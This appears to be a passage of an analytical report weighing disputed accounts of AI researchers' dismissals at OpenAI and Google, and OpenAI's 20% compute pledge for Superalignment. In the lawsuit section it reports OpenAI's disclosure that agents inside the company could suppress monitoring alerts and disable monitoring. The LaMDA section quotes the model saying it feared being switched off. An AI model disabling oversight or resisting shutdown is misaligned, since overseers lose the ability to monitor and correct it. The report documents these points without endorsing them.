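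The phrase "working norms" is careful, because staff can follow a workplace's norms and still break its written rules. The letter and OpenAI's statement might therefore both be accurate. The three seem to have recognized that the rules were unclear, because they asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with external safety organizations.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a note, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full. They wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said the company generally kept employment matters private and that a public exchange would not be productive. They also promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, which implies that they did not see the researchers' conduct as one.

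OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face inquiry. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because the first seems to imply that the work with evaluators was part of the misconduct, yet OpenAI did not cite METR to Fortune. The reporters may have asked different questions, and OpenAI may have declined to make the link without meaning to deny it.

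By the time of the Journal's longer story, OpenAI had distanced itself from two of the reasons the researchers had reported. Its spokeswoman said that Signal was not the sole reason, and that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the executive's email "itself". The second remark could mean that OpenAI accepted Wang's access as legitimate but objected to what she did with the email she opened. It could also mean that OpenAI did not dismiss her over the inbox at all, in which case she is mistaken about her meeting or someone there gave her the wrong reason. The company's first statement had mentioned "accessing" information as well as handling it, while the note of 9 October mentioned only handling. That change fits the spokeswoman's later remark, though the note may just be a shorter version of the same sentence.

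None of these statements clearly contradicts another. But OpenAI describes the misconduct mainly by saying that it went beyond Signal, the contact with evaluators, and what the letter mentions. However well the researchers answer the charges they know about, the company can say that others remain. OpenAI's answer has not been refuted, but nobody outside the company could refute it in this form, so it is weaker support for OpenAI than a specific accusation that had survived a reply.

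thezvi pointed out that OpenAI did not say whether it had told the three what the further breach was. If it had, they left something important out of their letter. If it hadn't, it dismissed them without giving them its full reasons. Balesni wrote that the company should write to the three directly if it had specific concerns, and predicted that it would not. A desire for privacy is a good reason not to publish an employee's misconduct but a poor reason not to describe it to the employee. OpenAI's lawyers may still have advised against putting it in writing.

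### Whether safety work was the real reason

The three describe OpenAI's motive slightly differently. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor AI. Balesni wrote that all three had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Wang warned remaining staff that they could be dismissed next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

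The three researchers' work lends these suspicions some support. Two of them had worked on the inquiry that revealed the scale of OpenAI's worst public failure. Balesni wanted companies to commit to not building a certain kind of model, and OpenAI had just released one that moved in that direction. OpenAI agreed with him that monitorability is valuable, but a company may welcome a principle and still resent a proposal to enforce it. Its agreement with the letter's recommendations is not strong evidence either, because, as thezvi noted, it would have claimed to support them whether it did or not.

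However, OpenAI had tolerated a lot of public dissent. Korbak had written publicly, while he worked there, that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had written that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Wang was one of 1,386 people, by her count, who had signed the letter calling for a slowdown. This makes it unlikely that public criticism alone was enough to get someone dismissed. But OpenAI's tolerance may have ended after the embarrassment of the summer, or it may have treated complaints on social media differently from effective pressure inside the company.

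OpenAI also had a real leak to investigate, because The Information had published details of a design that OpenAI was trying to protect. Even a company that valued its critics could be expected to look for the source. Its investigators would naturally have looked at people who talked to outside researchers about that subject. The same people were the most prominent advocates of monitorability, so the choice of these three fits both explanations.

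thezvi found that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case were more inclined to believe the researchers because of the company's record. thezvi also cited Aschenbrenner's dismissal as one reason to doubt OpenAI. But that dismissal is disputed too, and using it as evidence that OpenAI invents reasons assumes that the company invented them in his case. The exit agreements are better evidence because OpenAI admitted the main point about them. They make retaliation somewhat more plausible but do not show that it happened here.

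The reason for the dismissals remains disputed. Based on what is public, the case against Wang looks the weakest, since OpenAI says it has no problem with her access and has not publicly contradicted her account of reporting the mistake. The case against Korbak and Balesni is somewhat stronger because both used Signal, which the company had not approved. That could justify a penalty short of dismissal, and OpenAI has not said how it punishes others who do the same.

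### Access for METR and Redwood

Most of the researchers' claims depend on private meetings, but outsiders could see whether one of their fears came true. They wrote that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving external auditors "much more limited access and scope". On 12 September, before the dismissals, Sam Altman had promised to follow Anthropic in expanding evaluators' access.

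OpenAI repeated that commitment in its note of 9 October, and said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors and would announce the details within weeks. Later that month it said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. The spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI would soon announce continuing collaborations with several companies.

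This weakens the fear that OpenAI would cut METR off, because a company looking for an excuse to do so would have had little reason to advertise a pilot with the two organizations at the centre of the dispute. But the pilot has already ended, and the contracts OpenAI is about to sign might give its assessors much or little.

The researchers' fear that access would narrow is still untested. METR's earlier investigation, which METR described as "brief" in its report, had also been limited, so the October redactions don't by themselves show that OpenAI became more restrictive after the dismissals. Some redactions are also reasonable if the alternative is publishing a model's design. The terms of the new contracts would be better evidence, especially whether METR may choose what to investigate and publish its conclusions without OpenAI's consent. Even generous terms would not prove that the researchers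 had been wrong to worry, because the publicity around their letter made it harder for OpenAI to restrict access.

They also said the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues. Korbak told the Journal that he was hearing from people at OpenAI who were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. This may well be true, since the company had just dismissed three people who did both and had not publicly explained what they had done wrong. But the evidence is his report of private conversations, and staff who felt unaffected would have had less reason to contact him. An anonymous survey of OpenAI's safety staff would be more informative.

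### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The case concerns the safety of OpenAI's testing, not the dismissals. In the opening paragraphs of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI's culture put growth and speed ahead of "safety and accountability". He also alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies.

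Those paragraphs mention employees only once, when the state quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI staff of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress in AI leads to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The state doesn't name the staff there or claim that OpenAI punished them for the warning, and it doesn't refer to Korbak, Balesni or Wang.

Pravda.ru's *California sues OpenAI over alleged loss of control* (2026), a short summary on a Russian news site, reports that the complaint makes a stronger allegation, that OpenAI discouraged employees from raising safety concerns. The summary quotes no passage that says this. Longer reports of the filing, including CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) and Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), do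 not mention it. It would be unwise to rely on the summary without seeing the complaint's wording. Even if the accusation is in the filing, it is only an allegation. The state makes its factual claims "based on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for what a plaintiff believes but has not yet proved.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, the Associated Press reported. He added that OpenAI took misalignment seriously and had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The reply did not address OpenAI's treatment of employees.

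The lawsuit adds evidence to the argument about monitorability. According to the same report, Bonta noted that OpenAI had disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. These disclosures support the researchers' view that oversight was becoming more difficult. They don't show why OpenAI dismissed the researchers, who could have been right about the danger and still have broken a rule.

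### Evidence that could settle the case

None of the three appears to have sued OpenAI over the dismissals, and no internal record of the decision seems to be public. OpenAI gave journalists part of a staff memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The memo repeats the company's position but contains no evidence for it.

California's case might reveal more about the dismissals. Bonta's office began a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The office has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. Korbak and Balesni are obvious potential witnesses because they worked on the company's inquiry into the attack. But the state would have to show that the dismissals were relevant before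 it could learn much about them, and it already complains that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated.

An employment dispute would address the question more directly. The report of the leak investigation should show what OpenAI thought each of them had done, and whether it found the additional breach before or after deciding to dismiss them. Messages between the managers who made the decision might show whether anyone discussed the monitorability proposal or METR's access. Checking Wang's requests to IT, her message to the executive and the inbox log could confirm or contradict most of her account within an afternoon.

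The most useful comparison may be with the other employees the security team questioned. If some of them had also used Signal with outside researchers and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain why it dismissed only these three. A convincing explanation might be that only these three had disclosed a secret, lied to investigators or ignored an earlier warning. If the only difference was that they had pressed harder for outside scrutiny, OpenAI would find it very hard to answer the charge of pretext.

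## Dismissals at Google where outsiders could check part of the claim

Google dismissed Satrajit Chatterjee, an engineering manager, in 2022 after he had spent more than a year disputing the company's claim that an AI method designed chip layouts better than people did. Outsiders could test a version of the method themselves, and a group at the University of California, San Diego, did. The dismissals at OpenAI, by contrast, left outsiders with rival accounts of private meetings. Outsiders could also read some of the records in two other Google cases. Blake Lemoine published the conversations behind his claim that the company's model LaMDA was sentient, and several emails from Timnit Gebru's last days at Google became public.

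### The chip-layout method

A modern chip has perhaps a few hundred large blocks called macros, many of them memory, and up to several million much smaller logic cells. Engineers must position the macros before they can finish placing and wiring the rest. A poor arrangement lengthens the wires, which wastes power and slows the chip. There are too many possible arrangements to try them all.

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, Nature, June 2021) reported a method that produced chip layouts in under six hours and matched or beat human engineers on power, performance and area. Google later named the method AlphaChip. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The program places the macros on a grid one at a time, and a simpler procedure arranges the small cells in clusters around them. The program then receives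 a score, which adds the estimated wire length to penalties for packing parts too densely and for crowding the wiring. Over many attempts, it learns to produce layouts with lower scores. Google also said that pre-training, or practice on older chip designs, made the program faster and better on new ones.

The Nature paper compared these layouts with the work of human experts and of older software, including simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s. Annealing starts from any arrangement and makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps the changes that help and, early on, some that don't, to avoid settling too soon on a mediocre layout. Annealing takes little compute and is well understood, so a new method that needs more compute ought to beat it.

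### Chatterjee's objection

Chatterjee had a doctorate in chip-design software, and his team at Google had the job of judging whether the new method was worth selling. The *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (Bohm, Ciarimboli and Ortiz, 2023) sets out his account for a California court. He swore to the facts he knew firsthand, but the complaint gives only his side, and he chose which emails to quote.

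According to the complaint, Chatterjee's team found in the summer of 2020 that commercial layout software was competitive with Google's method. Google's researchers had counted 13 wins for their method on 20 test designs. Chatterjee objected that the wins were spread across eight variants of the method, with settings adjusted for each design, while the commercial programs ran on their default settings. About a third of one commercial program's runs had crashed, and the researchers had scored the crashes as losses.

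His team then compared reinforcement learning with annealing inside Google's system and reported in October 2020 that annealing seemed to perform better reliably. A second study, which managers had suggested as a way to reconcile the two teams, was more favorable to reinforcement learning. It found that the two methods did about equally well on most blocks, but that annealing did better on crowded ones and was faster. According to the complaint, Joe Jiang, who worked on the reinforcement learning method and co-authored the Nature paper, reproduced those results.

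Chatterjee said that the paper was wrong, and he also told managers that overstating the method to a chip-software company could amount to fraud. Google was negotiating a cloud-computing contract, which he valued at $120 million, with that company. He later said that such overstatement could also mislead shareholders.

The quoted emails support Chatterjee's technical complaint better than they support the allegation of fraud. In one, Anna Goldie, a leader of the project, proposed telling the company only that Google did not want to turn the method into a product for now. The company would then "naturally assume that Morpheus doesn't compare *that* favorably", she wrote, using the project's internal name. Chatterjee's lawyers present this as deliberate concealment. The proposal was not frank, but someone trying to trick a customer into overrating a product would probably not want the customer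 to assume that. Eli Collins, a vice president, told colleagues at the time that he saw researchers who were perhaps hyping early results and a sceptic who was "rationally worried" about overselling to a partner, but that he did not see cheating.

### The dismissal and the lawsuit

In April 2021 Collins gave Chatterjee a written warning from Google. In the warning, as quoted in the complaint, Google said he had criticized another team's research unprofessionally, including by making "uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct". Google also accused him in the warning of calling the project a "train wreck" and a "tire fire", which he denies. The warning lowered his performance rating and barred him from promotion that year. A second inquiry that autumn found that he had not broken company policy, but Google let the warning stand. In February 2022 a senior director in employee relations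 wrote that Chatterjee had made "baseless claims" of fraud.

By then Chatterjee and several colleagues had written their own paper, known as *Stronger Baselines*, which reported that older methods beat Google's. On 23 March 2022 a company committee refused to let them publish it. Chatterjee replied that he would take the matter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and to the board of its parent company, Alphabet. The complaint dates his dismissal to 23 May, which cannot be right because he sued on 6 May. Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023) gives March, so the correct date may be 23 March, the day of the committee's refusal.

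If the quotations are accurate, Google and Chatterjee agree on more than OpenAI and Aschenbrenner do. Google had disciplined Chatterjee in writing for alleging fraud, and his lawyers contend that Google admitted in a court declaration that it dismissed him for the same reason. Google calls the allegations baseless and his manner unprofessional. Chatterjee says California law protected him when he made them.

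Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it was "a disagreement between scientists" and so an internal matter. In July 2023 Judge Frederick Chung tentatively refused. According to Bloomberg, he said Google's argument assumed that a personnel matter could never also be a report of suspected illegality. The ruling allowed the claims of retaliation and wrongful termination to proceed. The judge did not find that Google had retaliated, because at that stage a judge decides only whether the alleged facts would support a claim if true.

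No court seems to have decided why Google dismissed him. If the parties settled, the settlement would not show the reason either, since companies settle strong cases as well as weak ones.

### What outside tests found

Google released part of its code in January 2022. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, reconstructed two missing components and compared the method with annealing, commercial software and human experts. In their first version, a conference paper, they concluded that annealing and human designers outperformed the method. They redid most of the work for a peer-reviewed version, which describes the evidence as of November 2025.

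The redesign was largely a response to criticism from Google. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) had complained that the conference paper never ran the method as described in *Nature*. They wrote that its experiments skipped pre-training, which removed the program's ability to learn from experience, and used a twentieth as many processes to collect that experience and half as many graphics processors. They also wrote that the experiments stopped training too early and used test designs that did not represent modern chips.

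These were serious objections. A program without pre-training is a poor test of a claim about what pre-training achieves, so for the new version Cheng and colleagues used the pre-trained model that Google had released in August 2024, which had been trained on 20 blocks from Google's own AI chips. They raised the number of collecting processes from 26 to 256, half of what the Nature paper used, doubled the length of training and added designs for a modern 7-nanometre manufacturing process. They still used eight graphics processors, but matched the paper's batch size, the amount of data the program learns from at each step. Google's engineers had written that batch size was the main reason more processors helped.

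One of the new tests used a processor design called Ariane and a version of it four times as large. Ariane is the only 7-nanometre test design that Google has published.

| Method | Score, 133 macros (lower is better) | Wire length | Hours | Score, 532 macros | Wire length | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's pre-trained model | 0.761 | 0.94 m | 55 | 0.707 | 3.89 m | 189 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.750 | 0.80 m | 11 | 0.693 | 3.42 m | 10 |
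| Cadence's commercial software | 0.946 | 0.75 m | 0.02 | 0.992 | 3.05 m | 0.08 |
| Human experts | 1.126 | 0.93 m | not given | 1.233 | 3.83 m | not given |

On the smaller design, Google's model got a better score than the 0.787 Google had reported, which makes it hard to argue that the San Diego group ran it badly. Annealing still scored better, but the difference is too small to mean much, since repeated runs of Google's method on another version of Ariane varied by about as much. The difference in wire length is much more convincing, because annealing's wires were 14% shorter and the wire length from Google's method typically varied by only 1% or 2% between runs. Comparing hours alone understates how much more computing Google's method used, because it needed eight graphics processors and five further servers, while annealing ran on a single ordinary server.

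The researchers also took three designs through the full commercial process in three manufacturing technologies, nine cases in all. Annealing gave shorter wires and lower power use than Google's pre-trained model in seven cases each, and a better score in six. Google's model did somewhat better on timing, a measure of how far signals miss their deadlines. Cheng and colleagues credit it with six wins out of nine on total timing, although their results table shows five. Human experts generally beat Google's model on the two larger designs.

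Cadence's software had the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases, despite scoring much worse than Google's model in most of them. This can happen because the score only approximates the quality of the finished chip, apparently not very well. Among 30 good layouts of one design, the rank correlation between the score and total timing was 0.09, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A program can therefore get very good at lowering its score without making much better chips.

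Outsiders cannot rerun the main results in the Nature paper, because those came from confidential designs for Google's AI chips. Google's method might do better on those designs than on public ones, particularly after training on earlier versions of the same blocks. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* states that the company has used the method on three generations of those chips, and for a growing share of each layout. Engineers would probably not keep using a tool that gave them bad layouts, but their continued use of it doesn't show that it is better than the commercial tools Google could have bought.

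Cheng and Kahng also had a professional interest, because they had helped to write RePlAce, one of the older programs that the Nature paper claimed to beat. But Kahng had also reviewed the paper for Nature and written an admiring commentary to go with it, which he later retracted. The group has published its data and scripts, and others have reproduced its annealing results. Cheng and colleagues knew of no one outside Google who had reproduced the Nature paper's claims.

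### Markov's critique and Nature's review

Igor Markov, a specialist in chip-design algorithms, made the harshest published criticism. In *The False Dawn* (2023), he argued that the Nature paper withheld most of the inputs needed to reproduce its results, and that errors substantially undermined its integrity. He relied on "two independent evaluations", which found that Google's method lagged behind human designers, annealing and commercial software.

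Those evaluations were the San Diego study and *Stronger Baselines*, a paper that Google had stopped Chatterjee's team from publishing and that later leaked. Chatterjee's team was separate from the people who wrote the Nature paper, but it was a party to the dispute. Goldie and colleagues added that Markov had co-written *Stronger Baselines* and had not disclosed this. If so, treating *Stronger Baselines*, the San Diego study and Markov's review as three outside checks would count Chatterjee's side twice. Markov's arguments may still be right, but the independent evidence comes almost entirely from the San Diego study.

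Nature added an editor's note to the paper in September 2023, warning readers that critics had questioned its performance claims and that the editors were investigating. A year later it removed the note and published an addendum in which the Google researchers clarified their methods and reported that they had used the program on blocks with more than 500 macros. The paper has not been retracted, but Markov told Communications of the ACM that some of its deficiencies still applied "even with these new additions".

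Nature's decision is some evidence that the results were not fabricated, since editors who had found fabrication would presumably have retracted the paper. It does not show that the method beats annealing. Editors deciding whether to retract a paper judge whether the work was honest and sound enough to stay in print, and a paper can meet that standard even if another method works better with less compute.

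### Being right and being dismissed for it

Evidence from public chip designs strongly favours Chatterjee's technical claim that Google had not shown its method to be better than existing ones. The claim is not confirmed in the sense used here, because Google still contests the tests. His allegation of fraud has much less support. Proving it would require showing that people at Google knew their statements were misleading and meant a customer or investors to rely on them, which experiments on chip designs cannot show.

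An experiment also cannot show why Google dismissed him. Google might have dismissed him for the way he treated colleagues, as it says, even if annealing wins every future test. It could also have retaliated illegally even if it publishes its confidential designs and its method wins easily, because the California law he invoked protects an employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that he is reporting a violation, whether or not there was one.

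The technical evidence has some bearing on the employment case because it helps show whether Chatterjee's claims were "baseless". When he complained, he had test results from his own team, and a member of the other team had reproduced some of them. Those results and the later work from San Diego make it difficult to call his scientific criticism baseless. But Google's warning concerned his claims of fraud and misconduct, and a person can have good grounds for saying that a paper is wrong without having good grounds for calling its authors dishonest.

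Google's personnel files would provide better evidence of the motive. Chatterjee alleges that Jay Yagnik, a vice president, asked for permission to dismiss him, citing both his use of the word "fraud" and the earlier warning. The request would show whether that is true. The complaint also mentions numerous witnesses to a meeting in February 2022, at which somebody apparently accused him of using the word again. He says that he avoided it and that Google never interviewed the witnesses. Their testimony might establish what he said, but not whether Google would have tolerated the same manner in an employee with a more welcome opinion. As with Aschenbrenner, the company may have had more than one reason.

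### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Google's account of the Lemoine case has largely held up. In autumn 2021, Lemoine, who worked in the company's Responsible AI group, began testing LaMDA for discriminatory or hateful language. The conversations persuaded him that it was sentient, meaning it had feelings and experiences of its own. In April 2022, he sent managers a document making the case. Google put him on paid leave in June, and he took his claim to the Washington Post and posted a transcript online.

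LaMDA's replies in the transcript included statements that it was a person, felt joy and sadness, and was afraid of being switched off. Lemoine and a colleague had assembled the transcript from several sessions and edited some of their own questions, but Lemoine said they had not changed the model's answers.

But a language model trained on human writing would be expected to produce such sentences whether or not it felt anything, because people often write about their feelings and many machines in fiction fear being switched off. Lemoine's questions also invited the answers he got. He told LaMDA that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023), by the philosopher David Chalmers, reports that GPT-3, an OpenAI model, also agreed when somebody asked it the same question with the word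 "not" before "sentient".

The Post's reporter, Nitasha Tiku, had a similar experience with LaMDA itself. When she asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said she had treated it like a machine, so it had given her the answer she seemed to want. He may well have been right, but his explanation weakens his transcript as evidence more than it weakens her test, because he had treated LaMDA like a person.

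A Google spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said that ethicists and technologists at the company had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and found that the evidence did not support them. He also said there was a lot of evidence against sentience, but Google has not published it, and it is hard to see what it could be. Outside researchers mostly agreed with the review's finding. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said that people had not yet learned to stop imagining a mind behind machine-generated text.

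When Google dismissed Lemoine in July 2022, it called his claims "wholly unfounded" and said he had persistently violated its employment and data-security policies. He had posted conversations with an unreleased product on the internet, so outsiders could confirm that he had disclosed internal material. Google was no doubt embarrassed as well, but most employers would dismiss somebody for publishing confidential work after a suspension, and there is little sign that it treated him unusually. Lemoine would still have broken the rules if LaMDA had been sentient, though he would have had a much stronger justification.

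Blake Lemoine's claim that his conversations with LaMDA showed it to be sentient has been weakened, but whether any such system could be sentient remains unsettled. Researchers disagree about what produces consciousness in animals and have no accepted test for it in machines. David Chalmers put the chance that the language models of the time were conscious at under 10%, and thought it considerably higher for the systems that might follow within a decade. The episode showed only that a model's own statements are very poor evidence of sentience, though many people remember it as proof that the idea of a sentient model is absurd.

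### Timnit Gebru's emails

Most of the messages that bear on whether Gebru resigned or Google dismissed her are public. She co-wrote a paper with Bender and others on the risks of large language models, including their environmental impact and the biases they absorb from training text. In November 2020, Megan Kacholia, a Google vice president, told her to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it.

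Gebru replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. If Google did not meet them, she said, she would work out a date for leaving. Her email does not seem to be public in full, but both sides describe it similarly. She also wrote to an internal group of colleagues, criticizing Google's diversity record and its treatment of the paper.

In a reply that Gebru posted on Twitter, Kacholia rejected the conditions and accepted what she called Gebru's resignation. She also ended Gebru's employment sooner than Gebru had proposed, saying that Gebru's message to colleagues was not how a Google manager should behave. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research and later a target of Chatterjee's complaint, told staff that the company respected Gebru's decision to resign.

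The emails leave few facts in dispute, but the two sides disagree about whether Gebru resigned or was dismissed. She had offered to leave under certain conditions, on a date still to be agreed. Google made her departure immediate and gave her conduct as the reason. That looks more like a dismissal, although her ultimatum gave Google the opportunity to act and some basis for calling it a resignation.

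Dean had told staff that the paper did not meet Google's standard for publication because it reached reviewers too late and ignored relevant research, including work on making models more efficient. An academic conference on fairness and accountability accepted it, and it appeared in March 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, with Gebru's name on it, and became one of the best-known papers on the subject. Its acceptance weakens the suggestion that it was unfit to publish, but Google's reviewers could still have had sensible criticisms. It remains disputed whether managers gave more weight to those criticisms or to the paper's inconvenience for a company building such models, and the published emails do not show which.

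## The dispute over 20% of OpenAI's compute

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised to dedicate 20% of its compute to the problem the team would work on. After OpenAI dissolved the team, people familiar with its work told a reporter that the team had never received close to that share. OpenAI says it is keeping the promise. Both accounts could be accurate, because OpenAI's wording could cover very different amounts of compute and there is no public record of how it divided its compute.

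### The wording of the pledge

At the start of OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced a new team and said OpenAI was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, they repeated the pledge and specified that the compute would go to superintelligence alignment "over the next four years". Superintelligence alignment means getting systems much smarter than people to do what people intend.

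The opening lines suggest that the compute was for the team. The team and the pledge are announced in the same sentence, and the next one invites researchers to join, so anyone deciding whether to apply would reasonably have expected to use that compute. In the later passage, Leike and Sutskever called the team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but added that they expected "many teams to contribute", so work on superintelligence alignment elsewhere in the company could presumably count too. They also described the team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing work on misuse, bias, disinformation and the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. A reader in 2023 would have had little reason to think that the 20% would cover that existing work as well.

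The words "secured to date" tie the pledge to the compute OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023, so any compute it secured later does not increase the amount. The phrase does not specify whether "secured" meant only chips already running or also capacity OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. The difference could be large because OpenAI was growing so fast.

The four years end in July 2027, and the announcement contains no schedule for the years in between. Leike and Sutskever's research plan gave OpenAI a fairly good reason to spend most of the compute late. They wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, which might take little compute, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work.

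People who repeated the pledge often simplified it and made it sound larger. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #14*, a newsletter on the announcement, described a team "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". This wording gave the full 20% to the team and left out that the pledge covered only compute already secured. Leike also left out that limit when he wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He was probably just being brief, but the remark suggests that he, one of the two people who wrote the pledge, expected it to be substantial.

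### Leike's complaint

On 17 May 2024 Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on X. "Sometimes we were struggling for compute," he wrote of his team's past few months, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*. He thought the company should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point".

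Leike said that his team was sometimes short of compute, but he did not accuse OpenAI of breaking the 20% pledge. A team can run short even if it receives everything its company promised, because researchers who run large experiments can usually use more chips. A team that had received a twentieth of what it expected might also have said the same thing.

Leike ran the team, so he was well placed to know about the shortage. In the parts of their reply that the press quoted, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI was unsure when it would reach its "safety bar for releases" and that it would be acceptable if this delayed a product, but they did not contradict Leike or mention his team's compute. His complaint is therefore very likely true, although no document or admission confirms it.

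Leike's restraint doesn't show that OpenAI had kept the pledge. When he posted, the company had not yet withdrawn the exit terms under which departing employees could lose their vested equity. Whether those terms affected what he wrote is unknown.

### The unnamed sources

Four days later, Kahn (2024) reported the stronger claim in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*. Half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the Superalignment team said OpenAI had never given the team the promised compute.

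Kahn's sources said that OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and that researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings. They said the team's regular budget was far below 20% and senior managers routinely rejected its flex requests. They also said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and that others, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

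The team had about 25 members when OpenAI dissolved it. In December 2023, it had published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source said a lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it became worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive and then stopped working at the company after Altman returned. Several thought Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win it compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. If the five are right, the team may have suffered mainly from losing its advocate, or perhaps from resentment over the vote. If the shortage began earlier, OpenAI may never have budgeted for the pledge.

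Accounts from half a dozen people who can describe the budgeting process and name the executives involved are much better evidence than one person's general complaint. The sources had good reason to stay anonymous, because they feared for their jobs or equity. But they may all have come from the same small team or worked closely with it. If so, they would know about the team's requests and the refusals, but much less about what other teams were spending on similar work.

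The refusals are also hard to interpret without a comparison to other teams' requests. OpenAI may have rejected most flex requests from every team because it did not have enough chips. If it routinely approved product teams' requests while rejecting Superalignment's, the refusals would be good evidence of its priorities.

One source told Kahn that OpenAI had never set clear rules for calculating the 20%. The team did not know whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and then most of the total in the fourth. The lack of clear rules makes it harder to say that OpenAI had already broken its promise in May 2024. It also reflects badly on the company, because managers who seriously intended to provide that much compute would normally tell the researchers when to expect it.

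All the sources agreed that the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Kahn does not give the percentage it did receive. Either 10% or 1% would fit the sources' description, but the team would have had much stronger grounds for complaint at 1%.

### OpenAI's answer to the senators

In a letter dated 22 July (U.S. Senate, 2024), Brian Schatz of Hawaii and four other senators asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% "of its computing resources to research on AI safety". They asked what steps it was taking if so, and what the actual percentage was if not.

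The senators cited the original announcement in a footnote, but their question did not match it. They did not mention that the commitment covered only compute OpenAI had already secured, and they asked about "AI safety" instead of superintelligence alignment, a much narrower field. They also asked for a percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could say yes without giving one.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He added that OpenAI had always meant the commitment for safety work across the company, not for one team. He did not say how much compute it had allocated.

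Altman repeated the point on X the next day. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* reproduces his post, in which he wrote that OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20% of its computing resources "to safety efforts across the entire company", "as we said last july". But the July pledge was for 20% of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date", and it was for superintelligence alignment. Omitting "secured to date" would make the promise much larger if he meant it literally, because 20% would then also apply to compute OpenAI acquired later. He also broadened the purpose to "safety efforts", which made the promise much easier to keep.

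OpenAI is right that the announcement did not reserve all the compute for one team, since Leike and Sutskever wrote that many teams would contribute. The announcement gives much less support to the idea that any safety work counts toward the 20%. OpenAI could describe many activities as safety, including training ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests, screening users' messages and testing models before release. A company selling a chatbot needs to do most of this work anyway, so if all of it counts, OpenAI might have reached 20% without doing anything extra to meet the pledge.

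The people who spoke to Kahn plainly thought OpenAI had promised the compute to the Superalignment team. Their understanding is some evidence of what managers had told the staff, but they were close to the team that stood to receive the compute. Employees on OpenAI's other safety teams may have understood the pledge differently.

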